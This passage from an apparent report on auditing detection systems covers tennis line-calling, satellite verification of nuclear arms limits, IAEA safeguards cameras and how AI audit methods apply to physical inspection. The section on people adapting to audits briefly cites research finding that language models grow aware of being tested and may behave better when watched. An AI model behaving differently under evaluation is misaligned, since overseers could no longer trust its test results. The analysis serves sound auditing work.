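Accuracy tests cannot reveal the problem because they count only what happens while the system is working. If *d* is the detection probability while the system is running and *A* is its availability, the share of time it is running, the overall detection probability is *Ad*. The ITF tests for breakdowns separately. It wants an average of at least 80 hours between them, and a Gold system must have a back-up that can restore live calls within five minutes. Together these would limit downtime to about 0.1%.

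That calculation assumes that somebody notices each breakdown immediately. If each one went unnoticed for two hours, the system would be down about 2.5% of the time. On Centre Court, a player noticed within a game because the ball was clearly long, but nobody is watching a weld to notice when a detector misses a crack. Suppose a crack detector fails silently once a year and the plant checks it once a month. Each failure then lasts about 15 days on average, or 4% of the year, which lowers the overall detection probability from 95% to 91%. The extra misses all occur during the failure, when the detector gives the plant no protection.

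The simplest remedy is a signal that the system is running. The ITF's rules require equipment that lets the umpire monitor a Gold system's status during play. The signal should depend on the tracking itself, because a light that shows only that the computer has power would have stayed on throughout Pavlyuchenkova's service game.

Auditors can also use the records to distinguish "in" from "not measured". In ITF's reliability audit, the vendor supplies the time and position of every bounce the system detected, and the auditors compare them with video. They count a missed bounce as a failure even if the ball was in, so they can find tracking gaps whether or not any balls landed out. A weld inspection system could similarly record a measurement for every weld it clears. But ITF's auditors begin with only two matches, and the vendor may first name matches whose data are missing or unsuitable.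 An outage could be why a match's data are missing, so an auditor should choose the matches before hearing which ones to leave out.

Review officials also keep a fault log during tournaments, and each fault carries penalty points. Under the 2026 rules, a missing call that makes the umpire step in adds 10 points. A Gold system used for 64 matches can receive 128 points before it risks a formal strike, and it takes three active strikes to suspend its classification.

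## Nuclear arms control by satellite: when the inspected side controls the scene

American and Russian inspectors used to visit each other's bases to check how many nuclear weapons were there. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a report from Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists, proposes checking by satellite instead, with help from the inspected state. That state would control the bases, the silo doors and the timetable, so it could influence what the satellites see. An auditor of such a system could not plant defects to test it or visit a base to confirm a result, and would have to assume that the inspected state knows when the satellites pass.

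### What inspectors did under New START

The United States and Russia signed the New START treaty in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A launcher (a silo, submarine tube or truck that fires a missile) counted as deployed if it contained a missile. Each side declared where its weapons were, updated the data twice a year, reported changes in between and marked its missiles and bombers with unique identifiers.

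Each side could also make 18 inspection visits a year. Up to ten went to bases with deployed weapons, where the inspectors chose a missile and the host let them see its front section, which holds the warheads. Covers hid the warheads, so the inspectors counted the bumps under the covers and compared the number with the declaration. If the host said one of the objects was a decoy, the inspectors could check with a radiation detector. On the other eight visits, they checked such things as whether the host had eliminated or converted a launcher.

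Ten visits are a small sample. If a country had 400 missiles and had secretly added warheads to 40 of them, ten visits to randomly chosen missiles would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 40. The host could also change what inspectors found. After they named a base, the host had an hour before it had to stop traffic there, and Morić and Korda report that this was often long enough for Russia to drive its mobile launchers out.

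Inspection visits under New START had already lapsed by August 2022, when Russia formally suspended American inspections, according to AFP's *Nuclear treaty’s expiry signals shift for world powers* (2026). In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, and the United States stopped sharing its data in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Meduza's *The last nuclear guardrail falls this week* (2026) quotes the nuclear policy expert Pavel Podvig, who said the treaty's value lay in its "whole system of inspections, data exchange, and notifications" rather than its caps on weapons.

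Nothing has replaced the treaty. Tandon (2026) reports in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* that President Trump called for a new and modernised treaty hours after the expiry. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the two countries as still without arms control, after Moscow had offered to keep the limits and Washington had declined to talk under current conditions. In November, Blinova (2026) reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that Trump, Putin and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. If they agree on numerical limits, they will need a way to verify them.

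### Asking the host to open the door

States have used satellites to check compliance with treaties before. SALT II, a 1979 agreement that the US Senate never ratified, relied mainly on "national technical means", meaning a country's own satellites and other intelligence. Both sides followed it until 1986 and promised not to hide things from each other's satellites. Morić and Korda want to add "cooperative technical means", in which the host actively helps the other side's sensors see. New START set a precedent by requiring a country that scrapped a bomber to leave the cut-up fuselage in the open for at least 60 days.

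Under their proposal, the two sides would keep New START's limits and resume exchanging data and notifications. The remote checks would then work like this:

1. The inspecting side picks a silo or a submarine in port and names a time window. The host opens the door or the hatches while a satellite passes.
2. The host paints a code on each bomber that gives its type and declared base. Radar satellites watch the air bases, and software finds, counts and classifies the aircraft. When the sky clears, the system points a sharper optical satellite at the bombers to read the codes.
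3. To let the other side count warheads, the host uncovers the front of a chosen missile. This exposes the re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere.
4. Around warhead stores, software compares successive radar images for signs of undeclared traffic.

As in farm monitoring, radar can observe the ground through cloud and in darkness. It sends microwave pulses and records the strength of the echo and its phase, which depends on the exact distance to the ground. If the phase pattern changes between two passes, something has disturbed the surface, and tyre tracks that are invisible in a photograph can show up clearly. Morić and Korda suggest covering the roads to a store with compacted sand, or laying metal chains across them, so that trucks leave a clearer trace.

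The images could come from commercial satellites as well as spy satellites. A government that suspects cheating could then publish commercial images as evidence without revealing how good its own satellites are.

### What an image can establish

The proposal makes several claims, and some are much easier to support than others:

| Claim | What satellites can establish | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
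| How many silos exist | A good count, because construction is large and slow | Silos that nobody has found |
| How many bombers are at a base | A count of those in the open, and their identity if the codes are legible | Aircraft under cover or elsewhere |
| Whether a silo holds a missile | Perhaps, with the best government satellites and a helpful host | Unsettled for commercial images |
| How many warheads a missile carries | An upper limit | Whether the host exposed everything |
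| Whether a re-entry vehicle is nuclear | Nothing | Impossible to tell from orbit |

Silos are hard to hide while they are under construction. Each American Minuteman silo needed a hole about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide, so builders had to dispose of some 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In *Eyes in the Sky*, Korda (2026) describes how researchers without security clearances found 320 new Chinese silos in 2021. China had covered the construction sites with inflatable domes, partly to block the view from satellites, but the domes were so distinctive that analysts could search for them. The US military soon confirmed the finds. This is good evidence that large silo fields are discovered, but it cannot show how many smaller projects went undetected.

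It is harder to tell whether a silo is loaded. Morić and Korda examined a commercial image of a submarine with its hatches open, in which each pixel covered 30 cm on the ground. They could see five bumps in the tubes but could not tell whether the bumps were loaded missile canisters or seals to keep out water. This resolution is also too coarse to show the fins that distinguish nuclear-capable B-52 bombers from other B-52s, since each fin is about 30 cm long and would fill a single pixel.

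Government satellites capture finer detail than commercial ones. In 2019 Trump posted a classified picture of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and outside analysts worked out that the satellite could resolve 10 cm or better. Morić and Korda think images this sharp could show whether a silo was loaded, if the weather was good and the host cooperated. Commercial images are catching up, and Korda says several companies now offer 25 cm or better. Two companies also sell software-sharpened images at what they call the equivalent of 15 cm. An auditor should be wary of these, because software can make an edge look crisper without adding information about what is inside the silo.

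The host could make the task easier by lighting the silo, painting the missile's cover in a bright colour or placing radar reflectors in empty silos. These measures also depend on the host's honesty, since a reflector shows only that somebody put it there.

Satellite cameras cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a dummy of the same shape. But a missile with three visible re-entry vehicles carries at most three warheads, and the host gains little by displaying dummies because they count against its limit. The number of visible re-entry vehicles is therefore a useful upper bound on the number of warheads, as long as the host has uncovered the whole front section and the image separates every object on it.

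The two sides could also avoid counting warheads. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and a new agreement could assign a fixed number to each type of missile. Satellites would then only have to count missiles. Like the tennis rule that a ball is in when the computer shows it in, this would settle disputes without establishing the facts, since a missile counted as four warheads could still carry more.

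### Five passes under the same cloud

Suppose a bomber is parked at a base where it should not be. To identify it, the radar software must first notice it, then the sky must be clear for the optical satellite, and finally somebody or something must read the code correctly. If the chances are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9, the chance that the whole chain works on one pass is

0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.513

A chain with two good links thus identifies the bomber only about half the time, because of the weather. Repetition seems to solve this. If five passes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

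1 − (1 − 0.513)⁵ ≈ 0.97

The second calculation is much less secure than the first. Cloud often lasts for days, and the host can decide when to move the aircraft. With the same invented values for each link, the result depends heavily on these two things:

| Situation | Chance of identifying the bomber |
|---|---|
| One pass | 51% |
| Five independent passes | 97% |
| Five passes, with the sky either clear for all or cloudy for all | 60% |
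| Five independent passes, with the bomber in the open for each only 20% of the time | 42% |
| Any number of passes, with the bomber always under cover when a satellite is overhead | 0% |

The third row resembles the tennis cameras that all face the same low sun. The last row is different because nothing in the system has failed, so an accuracy test of any sensor or piece of software would give the same score as before.

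Morić and Korda recognise that, because orbits are predictable, a country could try to load a silo while no satellite was in view. They cite an estimate by Sandia National Laboratories that loading one large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, and conclude that satellites must pass more often than every 12 hours. If a satellite passed once a day at a known time, the country could start just after one pass and finish long before the next, whereas with passes every five hours, at least two would fall within any 12-hour operation.

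Loading also involves cranes and heavy trucks, which are visible in much coarser images than a painted code is, and radar can detect them through cloud. Morić and Korda point to simulations in which commercial satellites alone had adequate resolution and passed often enough to detect a missile being loaded. The case for detecting a long, bulky operation is therefore considerably stronger than for tracking one aircraft. For each activity, an auditor should compare the longest gap between useful passes, counting passes lost to cloud as missed, with the shortest time in which the host could finish, rather than rely on the average number of passes a day.

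As in alarm-only baggage screening, nobody rechecks what the radar software does not flag. The inspecting side could use a small share of its optical passes to check randomly chosen places where the software found nothing, which would give it some chance of discovering what the software misses.

### A test with no answer key

The 0.95 for the radar software is invented, and a real figure would be hard to obtain. Morić and Korda illustrate the idea with software that classified aircraft and helicopters in 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. They give no miss rate or false alarm rate in their text.

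To measure those rates, a tester would need many images whose contents are already known. The world's few heavy bombers sit at a handful of bases. Thousands of images of the same aircraft on the same concrete would have the same limitation as Virkkunen and colleagues' 20,000 images of three cracks, because they would show so few distinct objects. Open silos are rarer still. If the software recognised all ten silos in ten images of silos known to be loaded, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that it recognises at least 74% of such silos.

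The labels are a bigger problem. For a Russian base, they usually come from analysts who looked at a satellite image, so software that repeats an analyst's mistake is marked correct. A tester can check a doubtful label on a weld by cutting the metal open, but nobody can visit the base to check what the analysts saw.

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a study of how new technology affects arms control, Vaynman (2021) notes that baseline information about a country's weapons usually comes at least partly from that country's own declaration. Software trained on such data could learn a false idea of what is normal. Vaynman also warns that image classifiers fail in strange ways on unfamiliar inputs, and that small changes to an object's appearance can mislead them. As with smuggled weapons, a good average score on ordinary images would not rule out these failures.

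Very occasionally, a government releases a figure against which an outside estimate can be checked. In 2010 Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris, two independent researchers, estimated from open sources that the United States had 5,100 warheads. As they were about to publish, the government declassified the actual figure, which was 5,113. Korda presents this as a sign of how powerful open sources can be, and the estimate was only 13 warheads off. But it drew on years of budget papers and other documents that have no equivalent in China, and errors in its parts may have cancelled out. One accurate total for the most open nuclear power therefore does not establish an error rate for estimates of other countries' arsenals.

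A tester could do better with sites whose owner will disclose what is there. The United States could photograph its own bombers and silos from orbit and score the software against its own records. This would test the sensors and weather assumptions well but the classifier less well, because Russian aircraft look different and Russian silo doors lift up while American ones slide sideways. Reports from past New START visits could also provide some reliable labels for archived images by confirming which launchers and bombers were at a base on a given day.

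Exercises can also provide test cases, because the organisers know what is on the site. *Use of satellite imagery in support of on-site inspections* (Shin, Bedenko and Podvig, 2023) describes a field experiment in which a United Nations research institute simulated an inspection to verify that a military site held no nuclear warheads, and used commercial satellite images alongside it. Organisers could also run a blind trial of the whole verification chain, in which one team prepares the site as a host might and another judges it from the images alone.

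### Inconsistencies over the long run

Morić and Korda argue that verification works by detecting inconsistencies over the long run, as it did under New START, and they do not claim that satellites would catch every violation. A country might pass off one missile loading as maintenance, but if it did so repeatedly, the amount of maintenance would start to look odd. They also argue that small-scale cheating would bring no real advantage, since both countries could retaliate after any attack. The system therefore mainly has to detect build-ups large enough to give one side a real advantage.

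The arithmetic partly supports them. If each disguised loading has only a 5% chance of leaving a visible inconsistency, a single loading will probably go unnoticed, but fifty loadings have a 92% chance of leaving at least one inconsistency.

But honest activity can look inconsistent too. Suppose the host also carries out 400 genuine maintenance jobs, and 2% of them look suspicious from orbit. That makes 8 false inconsistencies on average, typically varying by nearly 3 either way. The 50 disguised loadings would add an average of 2.5, so an analyst who saw 10 or 11 inconsistencies could not tell whether the host was cheating or just had slightly more false inconsistencies than average. A patient host could also start with an unusually busy maintenance schedule so that later loadings blended in.

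Verification therefore depends on whether someone can resolve each inconsistency. Morić and Korda propose a joint commission where one side could ask the other to explain, and they consider a refusal to explain a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually found on site. Their view is plausible, and satellites would let an honest host respond quickly by opening the silo in question. An auditor could count the queries the commission closed with new evidence and those it closed with only an explanation.

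More frequent checks would also help, and an agreement could allow them because remote inspections disturb a base less than visits do. In the earlier example, with 40 overloaded missiles out of 400, ten visits had a 65% chance of including at least one overloaded missile. Forty remote looks would raise this to about 87%, even if cloud or poor visibility spoiled half of them. The calculation assumes that the host cannot alter a missile after learning it was chosen and before the satellite passes. Visiting inspectors kept the front section in sight throughout, but from orbit they would see it only for moments, and each postponement for cloud would give the host more notice.

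Morić and Korda argue that remote monitoring could have detected significant violations, and they offer one piece of real-world evidence. In January 2025 the US State Department assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, although inspections had stopped years earlier. This shows that American officials trusted their satellites and other intelligence to detect such activity, but not that a violation would have been detected, because as far as anyone knows there was none.

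Other specialists trust remote counts of launchers more than remote counts of warheads. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that both sides could probably monitor missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence by their own means, but that without notifications and visits they would grow less confident about deployed warheads over time. NIPP (2023), an American defence think tank, criticised arms control supporters for suggesting that the treaty's warhead numbers could be verified without inspections, and pointed out that the notifications those supporters relied on had also stopped.

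The proposal would restore the notifications, which answers part of that objection. Morić and Korda write at one point that cooperative measures could provide the same transparency as New START's verification. In other places they make a weaker claim, that the probability of detecting violations would start lower than New START's and approach it in the long run. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but they give no measured detection probability for either.

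### What better monitoring gives away

A host has reason to refuse monitoring even if it never intends to cheat, because the information that proves compliance can also help an enemy plan an attack. For example, an enemy could use a list of bomber bases to choose targets. Vaynman calls this the trade-off between transparency and security.

Ordinary satellite monitoring largely avoids the trade-off, because satellites take pictures with or without a treaty. Vaynman therefore expects small satellites to make agreements more likely. Cooperative measures bring back some of the problem, because an uncovered missile is visible to every satellite overhead, including those of countries outside the agreement, and painted codes would let an adversary track individual bombers for years. Morić and Korda reply that the viewing window could be short and its timing secret, that a camera hundreds of kilometres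 away cannot reveal a warhead's design, and that nuclear states have already published clearer photographs of their own re-entry vehicles.

Vaynman is more pessimistic about artificial intelligence. A host can limit where a fixed camera points and how sharp its pictures are, and can check both. It cannot easily check what the other side's software extracts from the pictures, and the other side will not want to explain how that software works. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a host must consider what future software might infer from data it hands over today. Hosts could therefore become less willing to allow monitoring as better analysis makes it more capable.

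The inspecting side would also have to keep its classifier's weaknesses secret, which limits the audit. Vaynman recalls that in 1979 American politicians feared the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of US satellites, and questioned whether the United States could still verify SALT II. A panel with security clearance could examine the tests, as with airport scanners, but in arms control both governments would have to trust the panel.

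How much uncertainty to accept is partly a political decision. Daley recounts that in early 1963, during talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. No seismologist had calculated either number. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. An auditor can estimate that a scheme would have an 87% probability of detecting 40 overloaded missiles, but cannot say whether that is enough.

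A government could also offer evidence without negotiating any agreement. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes an approach in which a state proves its own compliance using open data and widely available monitoring tools. But a state that chooses its own evidence can leave out whatever would count against it. The evidence would be more convincing if outsiders picked the sites and dates.

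### Cameras in someone else's building

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civil use to weapons, has long relied on cameras that it installs in places such as reactor halls and spent fuel stores to record what happens between inspectors' visits. The plant's operator controls the doors, lights and power supply, so the agency has to protect the evidence in several ways.

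Seals show whether someone has opened a fuel container or a hatch. An inspector attaches a seal with a unique pattern, records the pattern, and checks the seal against the record on a later visit. A seal is hard to open and replace without leaving a sign, though it does not keep anyone out. The camera's housing works on the same principle, which engineers call tamper indication.

Data authentication protects the images after the camera has taken them. The camera uses a secret digital key to sign each image together with the time and a running number. The inspectors have a matching key that can check signatures but not create them. Changing even one pixel makes the check fail, and removing an image leaves a gap in the numbers. Inspectors can also tell a quiet day from a day when the camera was off, whereas silence from a line-calling system doesn't show whether the system was working.

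A valid signature proves only that the image came from that camera and that nobody has altered it since. If someone turns off the lights, the camera will still sign the black images it takes. Satellite images need similar protection, since Korda lists manipulated satellite imagery among the risks to open-source analysis. Comparing images from several companies would expose many fakes, but neither signatures nor comparisons help if the scene on the ground was staged.

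The host has to trust the equipment too. *The Benefits and Challenges of Active Monitoring* (2013), by Brotz, Fernandez and DeLand of Sandia, examines this problem for a system of electronic seals on individual warheads. The host must certify that a device will not endanger the weapon or leak secrets. The inspecting side must authenticate it, confirming that it has no hidden functions and that its data are genuine. If the host builds the device, certification is easier but authentication is harder. Certification becomes much harder, and may be impossible, if the inspectors build it. Brotz and colleagues suggest designing the device jointly, or letting the inspectors take apart a random sample of the components.

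Before relying on a seal or a camera, the agency also needs a vulnerability assessment, a form of red teaming in which specialists who did not design the device try to defeat it. They estimate how much skill, time and money a dishonest operator would need to do the same. An accuracy test doesn't show this, because it measures only how well a camera records a scene that no one has manipulated. The specialists' estimate is a judgement about the attacks they thought of, and it becomes less reliable as tools improve.

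The cameras produce far more images than inspectors want to look at. One that takes a picture every ten minutes records about 13,000 in 90 days, nearly all of them showing an empty hall or routine work. Software can pick out the images in which something moved, and trained networks can search for particular objects, such as the heavy containers that carry spent fuel. An auditor who receives an accuracy figure for such software should ask whether it is the accuracy per image or per event. Suppose moving a container takes an hour and appears in six images. Software that detects containers in 80% of the images showing them will almost certainly catch the move if its misses are independent, but it may miss all six images if it does not recognise that type of container.

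This software is easier to test than the satellite classifier. Operators have to declare when they move nuclear material, so the auditor can check whether the software flagged each declared move. If it flagged 49 out of 50, its detection rate for declared moves is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval from 89% to almost 100%. Someone diverting fuel would avoid moving it in the usual way, so the inspectors should also ask the operator to move an empty container along an unusual route.

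When a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors can return and measure the material again. Brotz and colleagues would rely on the same remedy for warheads. Their system starts with a visit to confirm that each sealed object is a real weapon. If anyone later opens a seal, inspectors cannot be sure of that object until they re-examine it. Brotz and colleagues conclude that on-site inspections would still be necessary however well the system is designed, though there could be fewer of them. Morić and Korda's proposal has no initial visits, so a mistake in the first declaration could remain in the data for as long as the agreement lasts.

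## Where methods for auditing model decisions do not carry over

Most methods for auditing AI were developed for models that judge files, such as job applications, photographs of faces or typed questions. Their assumptions hold fairly well for files but often fail for physical objects such as welds, railways or missile silos.

### How auditors examine a model

An internal audit takes place inside a company before it launches a product. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, divide it into five stages:

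1. In scoping, the auditors review what the system is for and whom it could harm.
2. In mapping, they find out who built each part, interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a list of foreseeable failures that safety engineers have long used.
3. They collect the documents, including descriptions of the training data and of the model's intended use and performance.
4. They test the system, partly with inputs designed to make it fail, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
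5. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on repairs, or advise against launching.

Internal auditors can see training data and intermediate versions that companies usually keep from outsiders. But they share an interest with the company they audit, and Raji and colleagues regard internal auditing as only one part of a wider system of checks.

What an outside auditor can do depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds:

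| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the auditor chooses | Test sets and trial-and-error attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each output | More efficient attacks |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal signals, and the ability to retrain it | The strongest attacks, study of how the model works, and a search for hidden abilities |
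| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, deployment details and internal test results | Better-aimed tests, and tracing a fault to its source |

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, and use this to find the most damaging change instead of guessing. Black-box tests can show that failures exist, but no finite number of tests can generally rule them out.

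An assurance case gathers such evidence into an argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method from the University of York for building one for a machine-learning component. The method calls for 34 pieces of evidence across six stages, which cover the scope of the case, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the model and its deployment. Each stage ends with a diagram that links a claim to narrower claims, the evidence for them and the assumptions behind them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to the part of an emergency braking system that recognises pedestrians.

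Requirements become narrower when they are translated from the whole system to the model. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it. For the model, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. For a weld, "find every crack deeper than 4 mm" might become "flag 95% of the images that show such a crack", which would not cover cracks that don't show up in any image.

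*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels for outside audits of the most advanced AI developers, and says what each would miss:

| Level | Length | Basis | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually weeks | Black-box tests, with heavy reliance on the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | Internal records, staff interviews and repeats of some company tests | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
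| 3 | Years | White-box access and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Checks designed to withstand active cheating | Completely new ways of evading them |

The proposal gives a very rough cost estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit and describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

Auditing practice is at an early stage. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations that would assess its models from inside the company. Their access can include model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who objects that the assessors' remits are very narrow, only two of the organisations seem free to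 talk to employees, and none can read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen.

California will require auditors who check compliance with its AI laws to register from 2029, and will bar them from evaluating their own earlier work. But it does not require companies to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools. The farm payment rules provide one such tool by requiring the European Commission to demand an action plan when serious deficiencies persist.

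### Rerunning a scan does not repeat the inspection

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that AI systems are well suited to black-box audits because an auditor can easily query them repeatedly and the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. This is reasonable for a model that ranks job applications, because the auditor can submit the same kind of file that the model receives in use. In an inspection, a sensor has to create the file first, so an auditor who starts from stored files leaves that step and everything before it untested.

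Suppose a plant inspects welds with an ultrasonic probe and a frozen classifier. Somebody knocks the probe's bracket, and the beam no longer reaches the lower part of each weld. These invented figures are for 100 cracks before the knock and 100 after it:

| | Before the knock | After the knock |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks that leave an echo in the scan | 98 | 65 |
| Share of those that the classifier flags | 95% | 95% |
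| Cracks that the pipeline finds | 93 | 62 |
| Detection rate when an auditor reruns the scans, with labels based on the scans | 95% | 95% |

The pipeline now misses 38 cracks instead of 7, but the auditor's result has not changed. An expert working from the stored scans will label the 35 cracks without an echo as sound. Running the scans a thousand times would give the same answers. White-box access would not help either, because the classifier is working as well as before.

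If the plant had cut the welds open to get the labels, the same rerun would give a detection rate of only 62%, and the 35 scans without an echo would suggest a problem with the probe. The auditor may also know the position of a feature in the scan, such as the far wall of the pipe. If its echo has moved or weakened, the alignment has probably changed. This check detects only faults that also affect the far-wall echo.

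Rerunning stored inputs is still the best way to compare two versions of the software, as European test centres do with baggage scans. To test the sensor as well, the auditor has to repeat the physical inspection. Drug makers already do this by sending the same vial through a machine dozens of times. The nuclear plant could regularly scan a block with known flaws, using the probe in its working position.

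Hawkins and colleagues recommend similar tests. They warn that simulators often poorly represent sensor noise, such as stray reflections in a laser scanner, and want the real system tested wherever possible. They also suggest a shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in its real environment while an established one remains in use. In the example, the shadow system would need its own probe, because two classifiers reading the same misaligned probe would miss the same 35 cracks.

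### When the answer key is wrong

Scoring a model requires knowing the correct answers, and even AI developers who can check every answer by computer have trouble getting them. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software. A model solves a problem if its code passes automated tests. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before the set was published.

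OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them (82 problems). In 49, the tests rejected correct code for not following a particular design. One test required a function name that was not in the problem description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

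The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would then score 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% the best models had reached. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory, so a higher score might partly measure what a model had seen in training.

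OpenAI's audit was also limited because it examined failures. It could find tests that wrongly reject good code, but a problem whose test wrongly accepts bad code would probably not have been among the 138, because such a test produces successes. Checks under the American track waiver have the same gap, since they cover flagged places and can miss defects that were not flagged.

Engineers can settle a dispute about code by reading it and running it. For a physical object, establishing the reference answer may require cutting open a weld or filtering the contents of a vial, and auditors cannot open a foreign silo. They often have to rely on people's judgement instead, as in the Knapp test.

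Known-defect trials largely solve this problem for the kinds of flaw that someone thought to make, because the tester knows about each flaw whether or not the sensor detects it. When an auditor has to use other reference answers, the report should state what share of them came from a method independent of the system's own sensor.

### Errors that nobody reports

Complaints often reveal errors in automated decisions. Casper and colleagues describe European rules that may give people harmed by such a decision a right to an explanation, which may in turn entitle them to a remedy. These rights help only people who know that a decision went against them.

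Auditors of an inspection system usually learn about its false alarms but not its misses. A farmer whose claim an agency wrongly refuses will probably object, but one who receives money for an ineligible field has no reason to. A patient cannot know that a vial contained a fibre, and a passenger who got a knife through security will not report it.

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 claims and wrongly pays 1,000. If 60% of the wrongly refused farmers appeal, the agency will learn of 60 errors, all of them refusals. If it adjusts its software until the appeals stop, it will approve more doubtful claims and probably make more wrong payments. Complaints about queues could similarly push an airport to raise its alarm threshold.

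Some decisions about people have the same problem. One of Raji and colleagues' imagined clients wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A family that the tool wrongly flags can protest, but a child it wrongly leaves in danger may not be able to.

Complaints remain good evidence about false alarms. They can also reveal misses when the person affected can see the error, as when Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing because the ball was clearly long. Otherwise the auditor has to look for misses with a random re-check like the one for farm payments. If misses are too rare for that, the auditor has to use known-defect trials or covert tests.

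### People who adapt to the audit

The people responsible for a weld may change what they do when they know an inspector is coming, although a crack in the weld will not change. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw. Similarly, a railroad could slow its trains just before a machine inspection, and a state could load a missile between satellite passes.

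Some reactions to an audit are welcome. When a farmer corrects a claim after a warning, the audit has prevented an incorrect payment. An auditor therefore has to distinguish reactions that remove a defect from those that only hide it during the inspection.

Comparing announced and unannounced checks can help show whether people prepare for the announced ones. If an auditor randomly assigns items to the two groups, and 1% fail the announced checks while 3% fail the unannounced ones, the people responsible were probably preparing for the announced checks. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 770 items in each group. Undercover tests at airports are unannounced checks of the whole checkpoint, and *Frontier AI Auditing* includes unannounced inspections at its highest level.

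A language model may react to being tested. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested rose during training. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in use.

This matters for an inspection system only if the system includes a language model, for instance to summarise the reviewers' notes or decide which alarms a person should see. A network that only labels weld images has no comparable awareness. If there is a language model, the auditor could mix test cases into its ordinary work, as airports do when they insert fictional weapons into images of real bags.

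### Counting decisions instead of defects

Audits of models usually score one output at a time, which would be misleading in an example from Hawkins and colleagues. A pedestrian detector is right in 80% of video frames, and the car relies on the majority result from several consecutive frames. Combining frames helps little if the detector makes the same error in all of them, and the single-frame score does not show whether errors repeat. The same problem can arise with several camera images of one fuel container.

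The right unit for auditing inspections depends on the harm. An ultrasonic test produces many images of one flaw, so the auditor should count flaws. A track defect can remain in place through several inspections before it causes a derailment, so the auditor should measure how long it stays in the track. For arms control, the unit could be a complete missile loading, which may span several satellite passes. In tennis, it could be a whole game, as when the ball tracking was switched off at Wimbledon.

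Single decisions still matter to a farmer appealing a refusal or an engineer looking for a software fault. For other purposes, the auditor can group the records by flaw, by event or by period before calculating a rate. For track, knowing when the machine last ran over each defect an inspector found would help an auditor estimate how long defects remain and how many passes they survive.

### Explaining a missed crack

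An explanation of a model's output can be wrong even when the input is sound. Black-box methods test how changing parts of the input affects the output. Casper and colleagues report that these methods often fail to identify the real cause, and that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions. White-box methods offer more ways to check an explanation.

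Even a perfect explanation of the classifier's decision would not reveal that the probe was misaligned. The classifier cleared the scan because the scan contained no echo from a crack. That explanation is correct, but the plant still would not know why the echo was missing. The machines that measure American railroad track can also miss a defect, even though they may contain no neural network to explain.

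For a missed crack, the auditor needs to trace the failure through the pipeline:

1. Did the raw data contain an echo from the crack?
2. Was the echo still there after signal processing?
3. Did the classifier flag it?
4. Did the reviewer accept the alarm?
5. Did the repair crew go to the right weld?

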